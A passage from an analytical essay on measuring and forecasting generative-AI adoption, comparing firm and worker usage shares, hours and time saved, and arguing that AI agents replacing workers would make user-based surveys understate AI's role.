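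| Logistic curves, August 2026 refit | Share of US workers using generative AI for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) | 57% or 70% in May 2030, depending on the ceiling |

### Users, hours and output

The forecasts in the table don't contradict each other, because each is about something different. A firm counts as a user even if only a small part of it uses AI, so the share of firms using AI can approach its ceiling before most employees have started. If each employee independently has a 5 percent chance of using AI, a firm with 10 employees has a 40 percent chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 100 almost certainly has one.

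The definition of a firm that uses AI matters just as much. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, more than twice the share that told the Census Bureau they used AI that month. A firm that pays for AI presumably uses it, so the two sources probably cover different kinds of firm. Allen notes that the Census Bureau's figure grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. That was a rise of only 3.9 percentage points, and a reader who saw only one of these numbers could easily get the wrong impression.

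A group can have a larger share of AI users than another and still spend less time using AI. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI in a typical week, but they averaged only 1.5 hours. A much smaller share of American workers used it, yet their use in August comes to about 2.1 hours per worker in a 40-hour week, counting those who never used it.

Even within the same survey, the number of users, the hours they spend using AI and the time they save can change at different rates. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the time saved in May as 2.2 percent of all working hours, and the August figure was 2.1 percent. From May to August, the share of workers using AI fell by 10 percent and the hours spent using it fell by 16 percent, but the time saved fell by only about 5 percent. One explanation is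 that the people who stopped using AI, or who were missing from the August sample, had been getting little out of it. All three figures are uncertain, but a forecaster who tracked only users would have seen a larger setback than one who tracked time saved.

Weekly use is a better guide to habits than any use at all. The FRED Blog reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That 39 percent increase is slightly larger than the 36 percent rise in workers who used it at all. Weekly use doesn't measure how long workers used it or what they produced.

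Even a correct forecast of how many people will use AI needs at least three more assumptions to predict output: how much they use it, how much time that saves, and what happens to the time. American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent over three years, which is about the share of working time that American workers say they already save. If workers' estimates were accurate and the saved time went into more work, much of that gain should have happened by now, but most executives have seen none. Workers may overestimate the time they save, spend it on checking and polishing, or take it as free time. Firms may also need to change what people do before the saved time leads to more sales.

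### When the work has no user

All of these measures count people. They work for a calculator, which does nothing until someone presses the keys, but an AI agent can complete a job that no employee would describe as their own use of AI. Suppose 50 of a firm's 100 workers use AI. Agents then take over all the work of 30 of those users, who leave and are not replaced. Only 20 of the remaining 70 workers use AI, so the adoption rate falls from 50 to 29 percent even though AI does more of the firm's work.

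Hours assisted by AI would probably also fall, because nobody would be working the hours that the agents replaced. The expert panel's forecast of 18 percent could therefore prove too high either because AI spread less than expected or because it went from assisting people to replacing them. These outcomes would look the same in the survey, even though they would have opposite implications for workers.

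Device counts also became a poor measure of use for earlier products, as when fax moved into multifunction printers and the calculator into phones. But a person still operated each device, so researchers could have asked people what they did. A survey of workers would miss what agents do, even if its questions were well worded.

Other measures avoid the problem but have their own flaws. The same expert panel forecasts that AI will use 7 percent of American electricity by 2030. That figure includes electricity used by agents, but also electricity used to train new models, and more efficient chips would lower it even if AI did the same amount of work. Spending on AI has a similar flaw, because falling prices can hide rising use. A count of finished tasks, such as insurance claims settled without a person, would be closest to what matters, but no national survey collects one.

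Forecasting economic outcomes doesn't require counting users. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists and AI experts about outcomes such as economic growth, productivity and the share of people in the labor force. These measures are meaningful whether AI helps a worker or takes over the whole job. But they also depend on much besides AI, so a forecast could turn out right for reasons unrelated to adoption.
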